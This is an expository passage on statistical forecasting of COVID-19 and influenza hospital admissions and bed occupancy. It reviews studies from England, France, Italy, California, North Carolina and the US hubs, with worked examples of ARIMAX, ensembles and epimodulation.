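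## Forecasts of hospital admissions and beds, 2020 to 2022

Hospitals plan beds and staff around patient numbers, which are also a steadier measure of an epidemic than case counts. Case counts depend on how many people take a test, so a city that doubles its testing finds more cases even when the virus is spreading no faster. People who are seriously ill usually reach a hospital whether or not tests are easy to get. But hospital counts also have flaws. In England, an admission counted as COVID-19 if the patient had tested positive in the previous 14 days, so the total included some people who came in for other reasons.

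Hospital admissions also lag infections. Meakin, Abbott and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative assessment of methods for short-term forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions*, cite average delays from first symptoms to admission of 4.6 days in the UK and 5.7 days in Belgium. Occupied beds lag further behind. Manley, Bayley and colleagues (2024), in *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions*, report that in England's first Omicron wave admissions peaked at 2,040 a day on 1 January 2022 and occupied beds peaked at 16,696 eleven days later. Hospital data therefore give poor early warning, but forecasters of admissions have another series that moves first, which forecasters of cases mostly lacked.

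### Cases as a leading indicator

The simplest way to use cases is the ARIMAX approach, with one case term in an autoregressive model of admissions:

$$\hat y_{T+h} = c + \phi\,\hat y_{T+h-1} + \beta\, x_{T+h-d}$$

Here T is the last observed period, $\hat y$ is the forecast of admissions (or the real count, when h is 1), x is reported cases, and d is the lag from cases to admissions. The weight $\beta$ is the number of extra admissions for each extra case. Once h exceeds d, the forecaster must predict cases too, which with a 7-day lag means from day 8. If reporting delays leave the last three days of case counts incomplete, a 7-day lag gives only four days of reliable input.

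In the earlier worked example, weekly admissions were 400, 560 and 700, then 770 and 690. Suppose weekly cases were 7,000 and then 7,700, and are about to fall to 6,900. With a lag of one week, $\phi$ = 0.5, $\beta$ = 0.05 and no constant, the forecast of admissions for week 1 is 0.5 × 700 + 0.05 × 7,700 = 735. The ARIMA(1,1,0) on logged admissions forecast 837, and the outcome was 770, so the slowdown in cases made the forecast more accurate.

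For week 2, the forecaster has to estimate next week's cases. Assuming they grow by 10% again gives 8,470 cases and a forecast of 791 admissions, about 100 too many. The actual 6,900 cases would have given 713 admissions, 23 too many, so most of the week 2 error comes from the case forecast.

A longer lag would postpone the problem, but the link between the two series weakens as the lag grows. Meakin's team note that earlier forecasting studies found cases useful only at lags of four to seven days. The weight $\beta$ can also change over time. When a country tests more widely, it finds more mild cases, so each reported case corresponds to fewer admissions. A change in the ages of infected people also changes $\beta$.

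### Daily admissions at English hospital trusts

Meakin and colleagues tested how much case data help in forecasting daily COVID-19 admissions at about 130 NHS trusts, organisations that each run a few hospitals. They made forecasts up to 14 days ahead on 30 successive Sundays, from 4 October 2020 to 25 April 2021, a period that included two national lockdowns and the spread of the Alpha variant. Each time, they refitted every model to the latest six weeks of data for each trust, because they expected the local trend and the link between cases and admissions to change.

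The median trust admitted 1,839 COVID-19 patients between August 2020 and April 2021, or only about seven a day, so the daily count varied a good deal by chance alone.

They compared three models with a baseline that repeated the last day's admissions:

- A time-series ensemble averaged an ARIMA, an exponential smoothing model and the baseline, all of which use only past admissions. Including the baseline makes the forecast cautious. If the first two forecast 30 and 27 admissions and the last count was 18, the ensemble forecasts 25.
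- A regression used local cases from seven days earlier, and an ARIMA described whatever the cases did not explain.
- A convolution spread each day's cases over the following days according to the delay between a reported case and an admission. For example, if 10% of cases enter hospital, a fifth of them after 3 days, half after 7 and the rest after 10, today's admissions are 0.1 × (0.2 × cases 3 days ago + 0.5 × cases 7 days ago + 0.3 × cases 10 days ago).

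A fourth model, the combined ensemble, averaged the other three at each quantile.

England reported cases by local authority and admissions by hospital trust, so the team had to link the two. If 60% of an area's COVID-19 patients had gone to one trust by the end of September 2020, they assigned 60% of the area's later cases to that trust. For future cases, they used a published forecast that estimated the current reproduction number and held it constant. When the upper end of the forecast's 90% interval exceeded the area's population, they replaced that forecast with the average of an ARIMA forecast and an exponential smoothing forecast.

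The table shows the results at 7 days, including the relative weighted interval score (WIS). The last column covers 7 and 14 days together.

| Model | Relative WIS, 7 days | Trusts where it beat the baseline, 7 days (of 129) | Share of all forecasts that beat the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time-series ensemble | 0.84 | 125 | 82% |
| Regression on lagged cases | 0.83 | 115 | 75% |
| Convolution of cases | 0.79 | 118 | 75% |
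| Combined ensemble | 0.71 | 128 | 84% |

The models that used cases had slightly better average scores than the time-series ensemble, but they scored worse than the baseline more often. Past admissions alone gave a modest improvement almost everywhere.

At 14 days, the convolution model did worse than the baseline, with a relative WIS of 1.09. The combined ensemble still scored 0.76 with the convolution model as one of its three members. The ensemble was the best model for only 12% of forecasts but came first or second for 57%.

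All the models' prediction intervals were too narrow to some degree. At 14 days, the combined ensemble's 90% intervals contained 76% of outcomes. The regression had the narrowest intervals, about a third as wide as the baseline's, and the worst coverage. Meakin and colleagues suggest that one likely reason is that the regression treated the median case forecast as certain. Its 14-day intervals therefore left out the largest source of error.

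Meakin and colleagues then reran the models with the cases that actually occurred in place of the case forecasts. The convolution's relative WIS at 14 days fell from 1.09 to 0.67, and it beat the baseline at 125 trusts instead of 81. The regression beat the baseline on 26 of the 30 dates instead of 22. The combined ensemble's WIS fell by only about 15%, because one of its members does not use cases and another needs case forecasts only after day 7. Meakin and colleagues conclude that forecasters would do better to look for new predictors or add different models than to perfect the case forecasts. Perfect case forecasts were also unattainable, given how badly case forecasts did in the hubs.

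### Accuracy as admissions turned

The models' performance in England varied widely between dates. They gained most over the baseline while admissions were falling fast, by about 30% in the second half of November 2020 and by up to 49% from mid-January 2021. As in Germany and Poland in early 2021, methods that continue the trend did well during a long run in one direction.

The convolution's 14-day forecasts were notably poor on 8 November, 13 and 27 December, and 3 and 10 January. The first date was three days after the second national lockdown began. The last two fell on either side of the start of the third lockdown on 6 January, just before admissions peaked at 3,895 on 12 January. The case forecast assumed that transmission would not change, so it predicted that cases would keep rising through the lockdown, and the convolution therefore predicted too many admissions. Its 7-day forecasts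 from 3 and 10 January were also bad. The time-series ensemble beat the baseline at 7 days on 29 of the 30 dates, though it ranked third or fourth of the five models on 24 of them.

Better case forecasts would have fixed only part of this. Using the actual case counts would have cut the relative WIS of the regression's 14-day forecasts from 1.23 to 0.86 for those made on 3 January. For those made on 13 December, as Alpha was taking hold, it would have fallen from 1.33 to 0.99, about the same as repeating the last count. Something else in the model was wrong, perhaps the assumed number of admissions per case or the fixed seven-day lag.

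Simulated outbreaks give some support for expecting transmission (mechanistic) models to do better here. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (2025) tested 14 models on 324 simulated series of hospitalisations with different diseases and public health responses. Which models were accurate depended on how fast the disease was spreading at the time. Mechanistic models improved relative to statistical ones when the forecast horizon grew from 7 to 14 days. However, simulated epidemics follow equations much like those in mechanistic models, so they may favour such models more than real epidemics do.

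England's official projections used a mixture of model types. Manley and colleagues compared the combined projections from November 2021 to December 2022 with the individual models behind them. The combination was closer to the data during growth and decline, and its 90% intervals were widest around the peaks.

The way the models were combined probably contributed to those wide intervals. The English projections averaged the models' probability distributions, while Meakin's team averaged their quantiles. Suppose one model predicts 900 to 1,100 admissions and another predicts 1,900 to 2,100. Averaging the quantiles gives 1,400 to 1,600, a range to which both models give little probability. Averaging the distributions gives some probability to both ranges, so the overall interval runs from about 900 to 2,100. Models disagree most when an epidemic may be about to turn, and averaging the distributions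 widens the interval to reflect that disagreement.

### Other early signals

Paireau, Andronico and colleagues (2022), in *An ensemble model based on early predictors to forecast COVID-19 healthcare demand*, compared 12 models and 19 predictors on French hospital data from 7 September 2020 to 6 March 2021. The predictors included epidemiological data (such as the share of positive tests), people's movement, and weather. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a 2024 workshop report, lists the model types as ARIMA, regressions with smooth curves or several lags, and two machine-learning methods built from decision trees. The ensemble was the unweighted average of the models' forecasts.

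Adding early predictors could halve the root mean square error of forecasts 14 days ahead. Epidemiological and mobility data contributed the most. Paireau and colleagues then tested the ensemble on a second period, from 7 March to 6 July 2021, and on average it ranked first or second, depending on the error measure. The second period is the better test because the team had already compared the models and predictors by then.

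The gain is not directly comparable with the apparently smaller one in England, where even perfect knowledge of cases improved the combined ensemble by only 15%. RMSE gives heavy weight to large errors at a peak, which an early signal is most likely to reduce. The English team also forecast admissions for single trusts, which had only a handful a day, so much of the error was noise that no predictor could remove.

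*Forecasting hospital-level COVID-19 admissions using real-time mobility data* found a similar benefit at five hospitals. It compared forecasts from past admissions alone with forecasts that added test positivity across Massachusetts, mobile-phone data on movement, or both. Using both improved accuracy and extended it into a third week. Emergency-department visits may also be a useful predictor, since admissions tend to follow them by one to two weeks, according to the CDC's *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* page.

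The size of a region affects forecast accuracy as much as the choice of signal does. *App-based COVID-19 syndromic surveillance and prediction of hospital admissions* describes a Swedish project that predicted regional admissions from symptoms people reported in a phone app. In Stockholm, the largest region, the app-based model had median errors of 12% in the first wave and 17% in the second, compared with 14% and 24% for a model based on reported cases. Across all 21 regions, both models had median errors of 37% to 42%, and percentage errors were larger in regions that admitted few patients a day.

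### Occupied beds in Italy, California and North Carolina

Other studies forecast occupancy directly. Because it changes more slowly than admissions, it is easier to predict in percentage terms.

Perone (2021), in *Comparison of ARIMA, ETS, NNAR, TBATS and hybrid models*, compared 15 models using Italy's daily counts of COVID-19 patients on ordinary wards and in intensive care from 21 February to 13 October 2020. Four were single methods: a seasonal ARIMA, exponential smoothing (ETS), a small neural network that takes past values as inputs (NNAR), and TBATS, which extends exponential smoothing to complicated seasonal patterns. The other 11 were hybrids, which were plain averages of every possible combination of the four, unlike the residual-based hybrids described earlier.

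The automatic procedure chose an ARIMA(1,2,3) for ward patients and an ARIMA(1,2,2) for intensive care, each with one weekly moving-average term.

For ward patients, the mean absolute errors of the single models were 111 patients for the neural network, 115 for TBATS, 116 for ARIMA and 122 for exponential smoothing. The best hybrid, which averaged the neural network and TBATS, had an error of 105. In intensive care, the error was 12.6 patients for ARIMA, 11.6 for the neural network and 11.5 for the average of the two. Hybrids had lower errors than their component models in 87.5% of comparisons for wards and 72.3% for intensive care. All these errors were measured on the data used to fit the models.

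Perone also scaled the errors against a naive forecast and got values around 0.06, which would mean the models were about sixteen times more accurate than assuming no change. Dividing the ARIMA model's error of 116 patients by its scaled error gives an error of 1,840 patients for the naive forecast. The number of patients in the wards usually changed by far less than that in a day and by about that much in a week, so the naive forecast probably used the count from seven days earlier. The models' advantage would have been much smaller against the previous day's count.

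Perone then forecast the next 30 days, which is a better test. The table compares three of the forecasts with Italy's official counts, rounded.

| Date (2020) | Wards: neural network + TBATS | Wards: actual | Intensive care: ARIMA + neural network | Intensive care: neural network alone | Intensive care: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October | 9,624 | 10,500 | 1,175 | 972 | 1,050 |
| 2 November | 18,000 | 19,800 | 2,164 | 1,493 | 2,020 |
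| 12 November | 25,039 | 29,900 | 3,270 | 1,985 | 3,170 |

The average of the ARIMA and neural network forecasts was 12% too high for intensive care after ten days and 3% too high after thirty, which is good for such a long horizon. The neural network alone was 37% too low after thirty days, although it had the best fit of the single models.

The period strongly favoured extrapolation, because the forecasts started early in a steep rise and the comparison ended on 12 November, before Italian hospitals reached their autumn peak later that month. Perone advises using such forecasts only for short-term decisions, because they cannot account for new restrictions.

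Olshen, Garcia and colleagues (2022), in *COVIDNearTerm*, tested a simpler method through a complete winter wave. Their model assumes that today's number of patients is yesterday's number times a factor, plus random error:

$$Y_t = \phi_{t-1} Y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

The factor $\phi$ comes from the day-to-day ratios of the last two weeks or so. A value of 1.04 means growth of 4% a day. The method then moves $\phi$ part of the way towards 1, by an amount determined from past data, because Olshen and colleagues had noticed that trends in hospital numbers tend to reverse. With 100 patients and growth of 4% a day, the two-week forecast would be 173, but it would be 132 if the method halved the growth to 2%.

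The method computes intervals with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates 1,000 possible futures one day at a time, drawing a random change in the factor and a random error for each day. The median of the 1,000 paths is the forecast. The share of paths that cross a chosen level, such as 100 patients, is the estimated chance of reaching that level within the period.

They forecast patient numbers for six counties around San Francisco Bay from June 2020 to 1 May 2021 and compared their forecasts with those of the models in CalCAT, California's official forecasting tool. Most of the CalCAT models were transmission models. The table gives the median absolute percentage errors for the two largest counties.

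| County | Method | 14 days | 21 days | 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Santa Clara | COVIDNearTerm | 16% | 23% | 34% |
| Santa Clara | CalCAT ensemble | 31% | 42% | 58% |
| Alameda | COVIDNearTerm | 19% | 28% | 42% |
| Alameda | CalCAT ensemble | 35% | 47% | 65% |

Across the six counties, the 14-day errors ranged from 16% to 36% for COVIDNearTerm and from 30% to 59% for the CalCAT ensemble. COVIDNearTerm did worst in Marin, the smallest county. It was the most accurate method, or tied for most accurate, in 10 of 18 comparisons with the individual models. In San Francisco, a basic exponential growth model was more accurate than COVIDNearTerm at all three horizons, with an error of 17% at 14 days compared with 22% for COVIDNearTerm.

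The comparison favoured COVIDNearTerm in a few ways. Olshen and colleagues ran the model afterwards on corrected data, and they knew only when the rival forecasts appeared on the website, not when the teams made them. They also chose the two-week window and the weighting based on errors over the same months, though this made little difference, since the next-best setting had an average error of 25.3% instead of 25.0%.

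Every method did worst between December 2020 and February 2021, when patient numbers rose and then fell quickly. COVIDNearTerm predicted the fall after the January peak sooner than the CalCAT ensemble, which partly explains its greater accuracy. But each of its forecasts generally either rises or falls throughout the forecast period, so it too could predict a change in direction only after the change had begun.

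In *Forecasting COVID-19 Hospital Census*, Nguyen, Turk and McWilliams (2021) used local case counts to forecast the number of COVID-19 patients in 11 hospitals around Charlotte, North Carolina, and in a service treating mild cases at home. Local cases had peaked on 10 July 2020 and occupied beds on 28 July. The correlation between the two series was highest at a lag of 14 days, about twice the lag for admissions.

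The vector error correction model forecasts cases and beds together, assuming a stable long-run relationship between them. If beds are below the level that recent cases imply, the model raises its forecast of beds, closing about 13% of the gap each day (on a transformed scale). When cases start falling, the implied level falls too, which can turn the forecast of beds downwards. An ARIMA model fitted only to beds doesn't use this information from cases.

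The 166 forecasts made between June and November 2020 each covered the next seven days. The model that included cases had a median MAPE of 5.9%, compared with 6.6% for an ARIMA fitted to the beds alone. The 95th percentile errors were 13.4% and 14.3%. Including cases reduced both the median and the 95th percentile by less than a percentage point, so the ARIMA was nearly as accurate over one week.

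### What the errors meant for beds

Nguyen and colleagues decided that their hospitals could accept a median error of at most 10%, based on how a surge would affect bed capacity. Both of their models met that standard. For a hospital group with 400 COVID-19 patients, the ARIMA model's typical error would be about 26 beds, and one forecast in twenty would miss by more than 57. A hospital can cover a shortfall of 26 beds by opening part of a ward, but a shortfall of 57 might mean postponing operations.

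At two weeks the error is much larger. Santa Clara's 16% error, the lowest of the Bay Area results, corresponds to 64 of 400 beds, and a quarter of the forecasts there missed by more than 26%, or 104 beds. Hiring staff and buying ventilators take at least two weeks, so the forecasts were least reliable when planners had the most options.

When a forecast of hospital admissions is wrong, the resulting error in the forecast of occupied beds grows gradually. Suppose a region admits 50 patients a day and an eighth of all patients leave each day, which keeps 400 beds full. This ratio of beds to admissions is close to England's at the Omicron peak. If a forecaster expects 50 admissions a day to continue but 60 patients arrive each day, the admissions forecast is 17% too low from the first day. After one week, the hospitals have 449 patients, so the forecast of 400 beds is 11% too low. After two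 weeks they have 468, and it is 15% too low. With longer stays, the bed error would grow more slowly. Forecast errors for admissions in England are therefore not directly comparable with those for beds in Charlotte or California.

A single number is also a poor guide for a planner deciding whether to open another ward. The simulated paths in COVIDNearTerm give the chance of exceeding a given number of beds, which is more relevant to that decision. But these probabilities are only as reliable as the forecast intervals, and the 90% intervals in the English forecasts missed about a quarter of outcomes two weeks ahead.

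On 9 January 2021, near the winter peak, the Charlotte team switched from a single forecast to three scenarios for local cases, with a peak around 5 February, and ran their model forward 60 days on each. In the worst case, bed occupancy peaked on 16 February with an upper limit of about 850 patients, below the 1,250 the hospital group had set as its capacity. The team took the date of the peak in cases from a transmission model, so their own model did not have to predict it. Hospital managers could use the results for the narrower question of whether they could cope if the wave turned out badly, and according to Nguyen and colleagues the reassurance proved correct.

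## Attempts to repair the weakness at peaks, 2021 to 2026

The Charlotte hospitals avoided the peak problem by taking the date of the peak from a transmission model. Other researchers changed the autoregressive model itself, or its input data, so that its forecasts would change direction sooner. They made some progress, but rapid changes are still hard to forecast. In *Flu Hospital Admissions as of April 1, 2026* (2026), the CDC cautioned that its influenza ensemble, which combined 41 forecasts from 32 groups that week, may not predict rapid changes reliably, and reported that accuracy had dropped during such changes that season.

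### Outside predictors

One remedy is to give the model information that changes before the counts do. In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tested five such indicators on US cases from June to December 2020. The researchers forecast the seven-day average of daily cases per 100,000 people in 306 hospital referral regions, which are groups of counties whose patients mostly use the same hospitals.

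Their model predicts the case rate Y in a region a days ahead from three past rates (today's and those 7 and 14 days ago) and from an indicator X on the same three dates:

$$Q_\tau(Y_{t+a}) = \alpha + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\beta_j Y_{t-7j} + \sum_{j=0}^{2}\gamma_j X_{t-7j}$$

$Q_\tau$ is the quantile at level τ, such as 0.5 for the median. Without the γ terms, this is a plain autoregressive model. McDonald and colleagues estimated the weights by quantile regression, which penalises misses unevenly. For the 0.9 quantile, an outcome 10 above the forecast is penalised nine times as heavily as an outcome 10 below it, so the fitting raises the forecast until about 90% of outcomes lie beneath it. The sum of these penalties over all the quantiles is proportional to the weighted interval score (WIS), so the fitting minimises the same score that the hubs use.

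They also estimated separate weights for each horizon from 7 to 21 days, so every forecast uses only data already available. This avoids having to forecast the indicators themselves, as an ARIMAX must when the horizon is longer than their lag, though the indicator values are up to three weeks old by the date being predicted.

Three of the indicators came from medical insurance claims and measured the share of outpatient visits for COVID-like symptoms or confirmed COVID-19. Another came from a Facebook survey and estimated how many people knew someone nearby who was ill. The last was the volume of Google searches about losing smell or taste.

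Even without an indicator, the autoregressive model was competitive with many of the top case models in the US hub. Adding any of the indicators improved it slightly overall. The best model's WIS was about 20% below the baseline's at short horizons and about 10% below at three weeks. When McDonald and colleagues replaced the indicators with random noise drawn from each indicator's own past, the gains disappeared, so the indicators contained real information.

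The gains came mostly when cases were flat or falling. During rises, defined as weeks when the case rate was at least 25% higher than a week earlier, the models with claims data often did worse than the plain autoregressive model. A plausible reason is that the indicators led cases less clearly before a rise than before a fall or during a flat period, as McDonald and colleagues found.

Google searches were the only indicator that improved the average forecast when cases were rising. Google published the search data at least a week late throughout 2020, but McDonald and colleagues tested them with no delay, before a forecaster at the time could have had them. They did so because Google had published nothing before September 2020, which left no record of what a forecaster would have seen. The data were also missing in about two-thirds of the regions, where the researchers set the values to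 zero.

For the other indicators, McDonald and colleagues trained and tested the models on the data available on each forecast date. Insurance claims data arrive three to five days late and keep growing for weeks. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the final, corrected data, the scores looked up to 10% better and the ranking of the models changed. Two claims indicators that measure the same thing performed almost equally well on the final data but quite differently on the data available at the time. A retrospective study that uses corrected data can therefore choose the wrong indicator.

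The benefits were also less clear for whole states than for the smaller regions. State counts are smoother, so the autoregressive model does better there, leaving less for an indicator to improve. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* reports a similar result for hospital forecasts in California and Massachusetts, where case counts ran only slightly ahead of hospitalisations and no model that included recent cases was consistently more accurate than one without them. The small gain from cases that Meakin and colleagues found in England was for single hospital trusts, which admitted only a few COVID-19 patients a day.

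Adding predictors does not necessarily improve forecasts. *Integrating distributed lag non-linear models and deep learning reveals meteorological drivers* (2026) tested an ARIMA on influenza in the Chinese city of Putian, with weather, public health restrictions and testing volume as predictors. For influenza A, its 2023 forecasts stayed fairly flat while the share of positive tests rose sharply. For influenza B, they fluctuated when there was no epidemic and missed the height of the winter peak. The model was fitted partly to pandemic years, when the relationships between the predictors and influenza may have differed from those in 2023. Emergency-department visits look more useful as a predictor, though *Data Assimilation Substitutes for Biological Complexity in Hybrid Influenza Forecasting Models* found that they improved forecasts of influenza admissions in North Carolina by only 5.3%.

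### Adapting quickly after a break

Economists have a similar problem when a recession or a new policy breaks a trend. In *Short-term forecasting of the Coronavirus Pandemic* (2020), the econometricians Castle, Doornik and Hendry describe a class of methods they call robust, which avoid systematic failure after a sudden shift. A robust method will still miss the shift, but it should not keep missing in the same direction for weeks.

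The method for forecasting COVID-19 started from the logarithm of the running total. It divided the series into overlapping windows and allowed the trend to bend at any date. A selection program kept only the bends that the data supported. Averaging the results over all windows gave a trend that could change direction smoothly or abruptly.

To extend this trend, they averaged two autoregressive models and one moving-average model. They forecast the trend directly and also forecast its daily changes, which they added up. The second forecast was too steep to use alone, so they averaged the two. One version of the method also averaged forecasts that started from each of the last four days, then shifted the whole path to match the latest count. If the average put today's total at 10,200 and the real total was 10,000, the shift would lower the path by about 200.

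The early forecasts for the UK and the United States were accurate. The UK had 1,543 confirmed cases on 16 March 2020, and Castle and colleagues forecast that it would reach 10,000 around 25 or 26 March. It had 9,529 on 25 March and 11,658 the next day. For the United States, which had 4,632 cases, they forecast 79,700 by 26 March, and the actual total was 83,836. Their forecasts for China, where the first wave was already over, were clearly too high, and they expected to forecast too many cases in other countries once growth began to slow. When growth slowed, they switched to a version of their method that gave more weight to the last eight days, but they could do so only after the slowdown had appeared in the data.

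Doornik, Castle and Hendry (2021), in *Modeling and forecasting the COVID‐19 pandemic time‐series data*, compared one-week-ahead forecasts from two versions of the method with those of the US hub models. For deaths, their main version ranked fourth of 16 models in the early summer of 2020 and eleventh of 30 from August to the end of the year. For cases, it ranked 19th of 29, with a median error of 4,330 cases, against 3,190 for the hub's ensemble. About 10% of outcomes should have been above the upper limit of its 80% intervals, but 27% were. The test ran through the steep US rise of autumn 2020, so the method repeatedly forecast too few cases, the kind of systematic error it was meant to prevent.

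Some of the method's advantage over other models came from a weekly pattern that Doornik and colleagues added in July 2020. Los Alamos National Laboratory, whose forecasts they used for comparison, did not add one until November. Los Alamos forecasts for Brazil were too low when they started on a Monday, the weekly low, and too high when they started on a Thursday. Across six Latin American countries, the Oxford method had a median error of 1.01% on total cases seven days ahead, compared with 1.20% for Los Alamos, but Los Alamos was more accurate one day ahead.

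The Oxford team's regular forecasts extended no more than a week ahead, which limits the error from missing a peak. In the earlier worked example, the forecasts made around the peak were at most 20% too high one week ahead but about three times the actual figure four weeks ahead. A method that adapts within a week can keep the short-range errors small, but it doesn't help a hospital that needs two weeks or more to hire staff.

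### Logarithms and a national average

In *A single autoregressive integrated moving average with exogenous variable outperforms ensembles*, Felix, Rohani and Drake (2026) tested simpler changes to ARIMA by forecasting influenza hospital admissions in 48 US states in the seasons from 2022 to 2024. They compared 29 approaches with a standard automatic ARIMA and with the baseline model of FluSight, the CDC's influenza forecasting project. The approaches differed in whether they used logarithms, which outside predictor they included, and whether they used a single automatically chosen model or an ensemble of 27 or 64 models.

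Taking logarithms of the counts improved the weighted interval score (WIS) the most. Much of the gain may come from better prediction intervals, because a model fitted to raw counts tends to produce intervals that are too wide in the quiet autumn weeks and too narrow at the midwinter peak. Taking logarithms does not by itself make a forecast change direction at a peak.

The most useful predictor was the previous week's average admissions across all 48 states, which did better than temperature, admissions in neighbouring states, and the average for that week of the year. A national average is less noisy than a single state's count, so it shows more clearly whether the season is still growing. It may give some warning in states where influenza arrives late, but it can't help much in the states that peak first. The average for the week of the year reflects the season's usual timing, but it was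 based on few years of data.

The best approach was a single automatic ARIMAX that used logarithms and the national average. Ensembles usually did no better than single models, probably because their members were all autoregressive models fitted to the same series and so tended to make the same mistakes. Felix and colleagues did not test an ensemble of different teams' models like FluSight's, so their result does not contradict the evidence from the hubs. Their result also concerns a disease with one main wave each winter, unlike COVID-19 in the period covered here.

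Another way to improve ARIMA forecasts of influenza is to fit the model to a longer history. *A prospective real-time transfer learning approach to estimate influenza hospitalizations* compared ARIMA models fitted to the short official record of admissions with models fitted to the same record extended with artificial data. Compared with repeating the last value, the root mean square error was at least 21% higher for models fitted to the official record alone and 11% to 22% lower for those fitted to the extended record. Several extra seasons of data may have helped the model fit the pattern that usually follows a winter peak, though they would also have made its weights more stable.

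### Epimodulation

During the pandemic, Gibson and colleagues noticed that their statistical models kept forecasting peaks that were too high. They tried to build a peak into the forecasts with a method called epimodulation, which leaves the ARIMA model unchanged and multiplies its forecasts by a factor between 0 and 1. The factor shrinks as the predicted number of admissions grows.

The factor comes from the standard model of susceptible, infected and recovered people. If S is the susceptible share of the population, I the infected share and β the rate of transmission, new infections reduce S at the rate

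$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\beta S I$$

Dividing by S and integrating from the start of the epidemic gives

$$S(t) = S_0\, e^{-\beta\int_0^t I(t')\,dt'}$$

where $S_0$ is the share that was susceptible at the start. Incidence i is the rate at which S falls, so

$$i(t) = \underbrace{\beta S_0 I(t)}_{\text{infections if no one became immune}} \times \underbrace{e^{-\beta\int_0^t I(t')\,dt'}}_{\text{share still susceptible}}$$

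An ordinary ARIMA forecast resembles the first part, because nothing in it accounts for people becoming immune. Gibson and colleagues therefore put the ARIMA forecast $\hat y$ in its place. In the exponent, the sum of the forecasts replaces the integral, and a new parameter θ replaces β:

$$\tilde y_{T+h} = \hat y_{T+h}\; e^{-\theta\sum_{j=1}^{h}\hat y_{T+j}}$$

When θ is 0, the factor is 1 and the forecast does not change. A positive θ lowers high forecasts, and the reduction grows with each week ahead.

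The table applies this, with θ = 0.0001, to the earlier example, in which the ARIMA(1,1,0) model extended a rise from 560 to 700 admissions past the peak.

| Weeks ahead | ARIMA forecast | Sum of forecasts so far | Factor | Adjusted forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 837 | 837 | 0.920 | 770 | 770 |
| 2 | 965 | 1,802 | 0.835 | 806 | 690 |
| 3 | 1,082 | 2,884 | 0.749 | 811 | 540 |
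| 4 | 1,186 | 4,070 | 0.666 | 789 | 390 |

The mean absolute error falls from 420 to 197 admissions. The adjusted forecast peaks two weeks late, and its last value is still twice the actual number. With θ at 0.0002, the forecasts would be 708, 673, 608 and 525, and the error would be 71. But if admissions had kept rising as the ARIMA predicted, this larger θ would have produced a forecast of 525 for a week with 1,186 admissions.

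The method therefore depends on a good value of θ. For every earlier date, Gibson and colleagues compare the forecasts the ARIMA would have made with what happened next, and they choose the θ that would have given the smallest sum of squared errors. The exponent in their fitting formula contains only the single forecast for each date, whereas the example above uses the sum of forecasts. The two versions need different values of θ, so fitting and forecasting must use the same version.

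Early in a first wave, the best θ is zero. If growth is speeding up and the ARIMA forecasts 130 admissions for a week that brings 140, any positive θ would lower the forecast and make the error worse. A positive θ improves the fit only when growth slows and the forecasts start to overshoot. In a simulated epidemic with two waves, θ stayed at zero until growth in the first wave began to slow, then rose as the wave went on. The adjusted forecasts were more accurate than the plain ones mainly as the second peak approached. During the first wave of a new disease, such as COVID-19 in the spring of 2020, the method would have given hospitals little or no help before the peak.

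Gibson and colleagues tested epimodulation on daily COVID-19 admissions in the 50 US states and three territories. Every week from October 2020 to September 2023, they made forecasts for 1 to 28 days ahead with an automatic ARIMA, Holt-Winters (a form of exponential smoothing) and a spline (a smooth curve fitted to the series). The table shows how much epimodulation reduced the mean absolute error of each method.

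| Model | All forecasts | First Omicron wave (Jan–Mar 2022) | 7 days ahead | 28 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.9% | 12.3% |
| Holt-Winters | 12.5% | 23.3% | 5.7% | 15.2% |
| Spline | 8.2% | 19.8% | −2.0% | 11.3% |

The gain for ARIMA was largest at a peak and at long horizons, where the plain model was weakest, but most of the error remained. In the Omicron wave, the average error fell by 28.9 admissions a day (19.0%), from about 152 to about 123. For forecasts 28 days ahead, it fell from about 67 to about 58. ARIMA forecasts improved in every state and territory, though the gains shrank over the three years. The gain for influenza was larger, at 17.6% over all forecasts.

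Gibson and colleagues also applied the method to the US hub's ensemble forecasts from June 2021 to May 2023. It improved the forecasts by 5.2% overall and by 10.0% in the periods around four major peaks, which they defined as the nine weeks before each peak. A forecaster can identify these periods only afterwards. In most other weeks, the adjustment made little difference.

The method is less closely tied to immunity than its derivation suggests. In the transmission model, the integral runs from the start of the epidemic, but the sum in the forecast restarts from zero on every forecast date, so the method does not track how many people have already caught the virus. Gibson and colleagues describe it as a constrained bias correction, similar to those used in weather forecasting. The overshoot it corrects can have many causes. For example, if a lockdown ended the last wave, θ would rise just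 as it would if immunity had ended it, even if no one plans another lockdown.

The factor can only lower a forecast, so it cannot help when a new wave begins. In the worked example, the ARIMA forecast made three weeks after the peak was 301, 244, 207 and 181, while actual admissions were 310, 290, 330 and 430. With θ at 0.0001, the forecast becomes 292, 231, 192 and 165, slightly worse in every week. The difference is small because the factor stays near 1 when admissions are low.

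The adjustment can also make prediction intervals too narrow. For the hub's ensemble, Gibson and colleagues adjusted each quantile separately, which lowers the high quantiles by more than the low ones. The same method changes the ARIMA's 95% interval four weeks ahead from 774–1,816 to 567–1,058. The new interval is less than half as wide and still does not contain the outcome of 390. The gains for ARIMA, Holt-Winters and the spline are in mean absolute error, which does not assess prediction intervals.

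Gibson and colleagues advise forecasters to test the method on past data before using it in a live outbreak. They also suggest learning θ from particular phases of earlier waves, such as growth or decline, because the method currently uses one value for all phases. For diseases with a regular season, they think a seasonal ARIMA might do better.

### Sub-epidemic models and wastewater

A different approach replaces the ARIMA with a curve that is bound to slow down. The n-sub-epidemic framework treats an epidemic as a sum of overlapping smaller waves, for example in different regions or age groups. Each wave follows a logistic growth equation:

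$$\frac{dC}{dt} = r\,C^{p}\left(1-\frac{C}{K}\right)$$

In the original version, C is the cumulative number of cases in the wave, r sets the speed of growth, p allows for growth slower than exponential, and K is the wave's final size. New cases per week, dC/dt, rise at first, then fall as C approaches K. For example, if p is 1, r is 0.5 a week and K is 10,000, there are 800 new cases a week when C is 2,000, 1,250 when it is 5,000, and 800 again when it is 8,000. A new wave starts once the previous wave passes a threshold.

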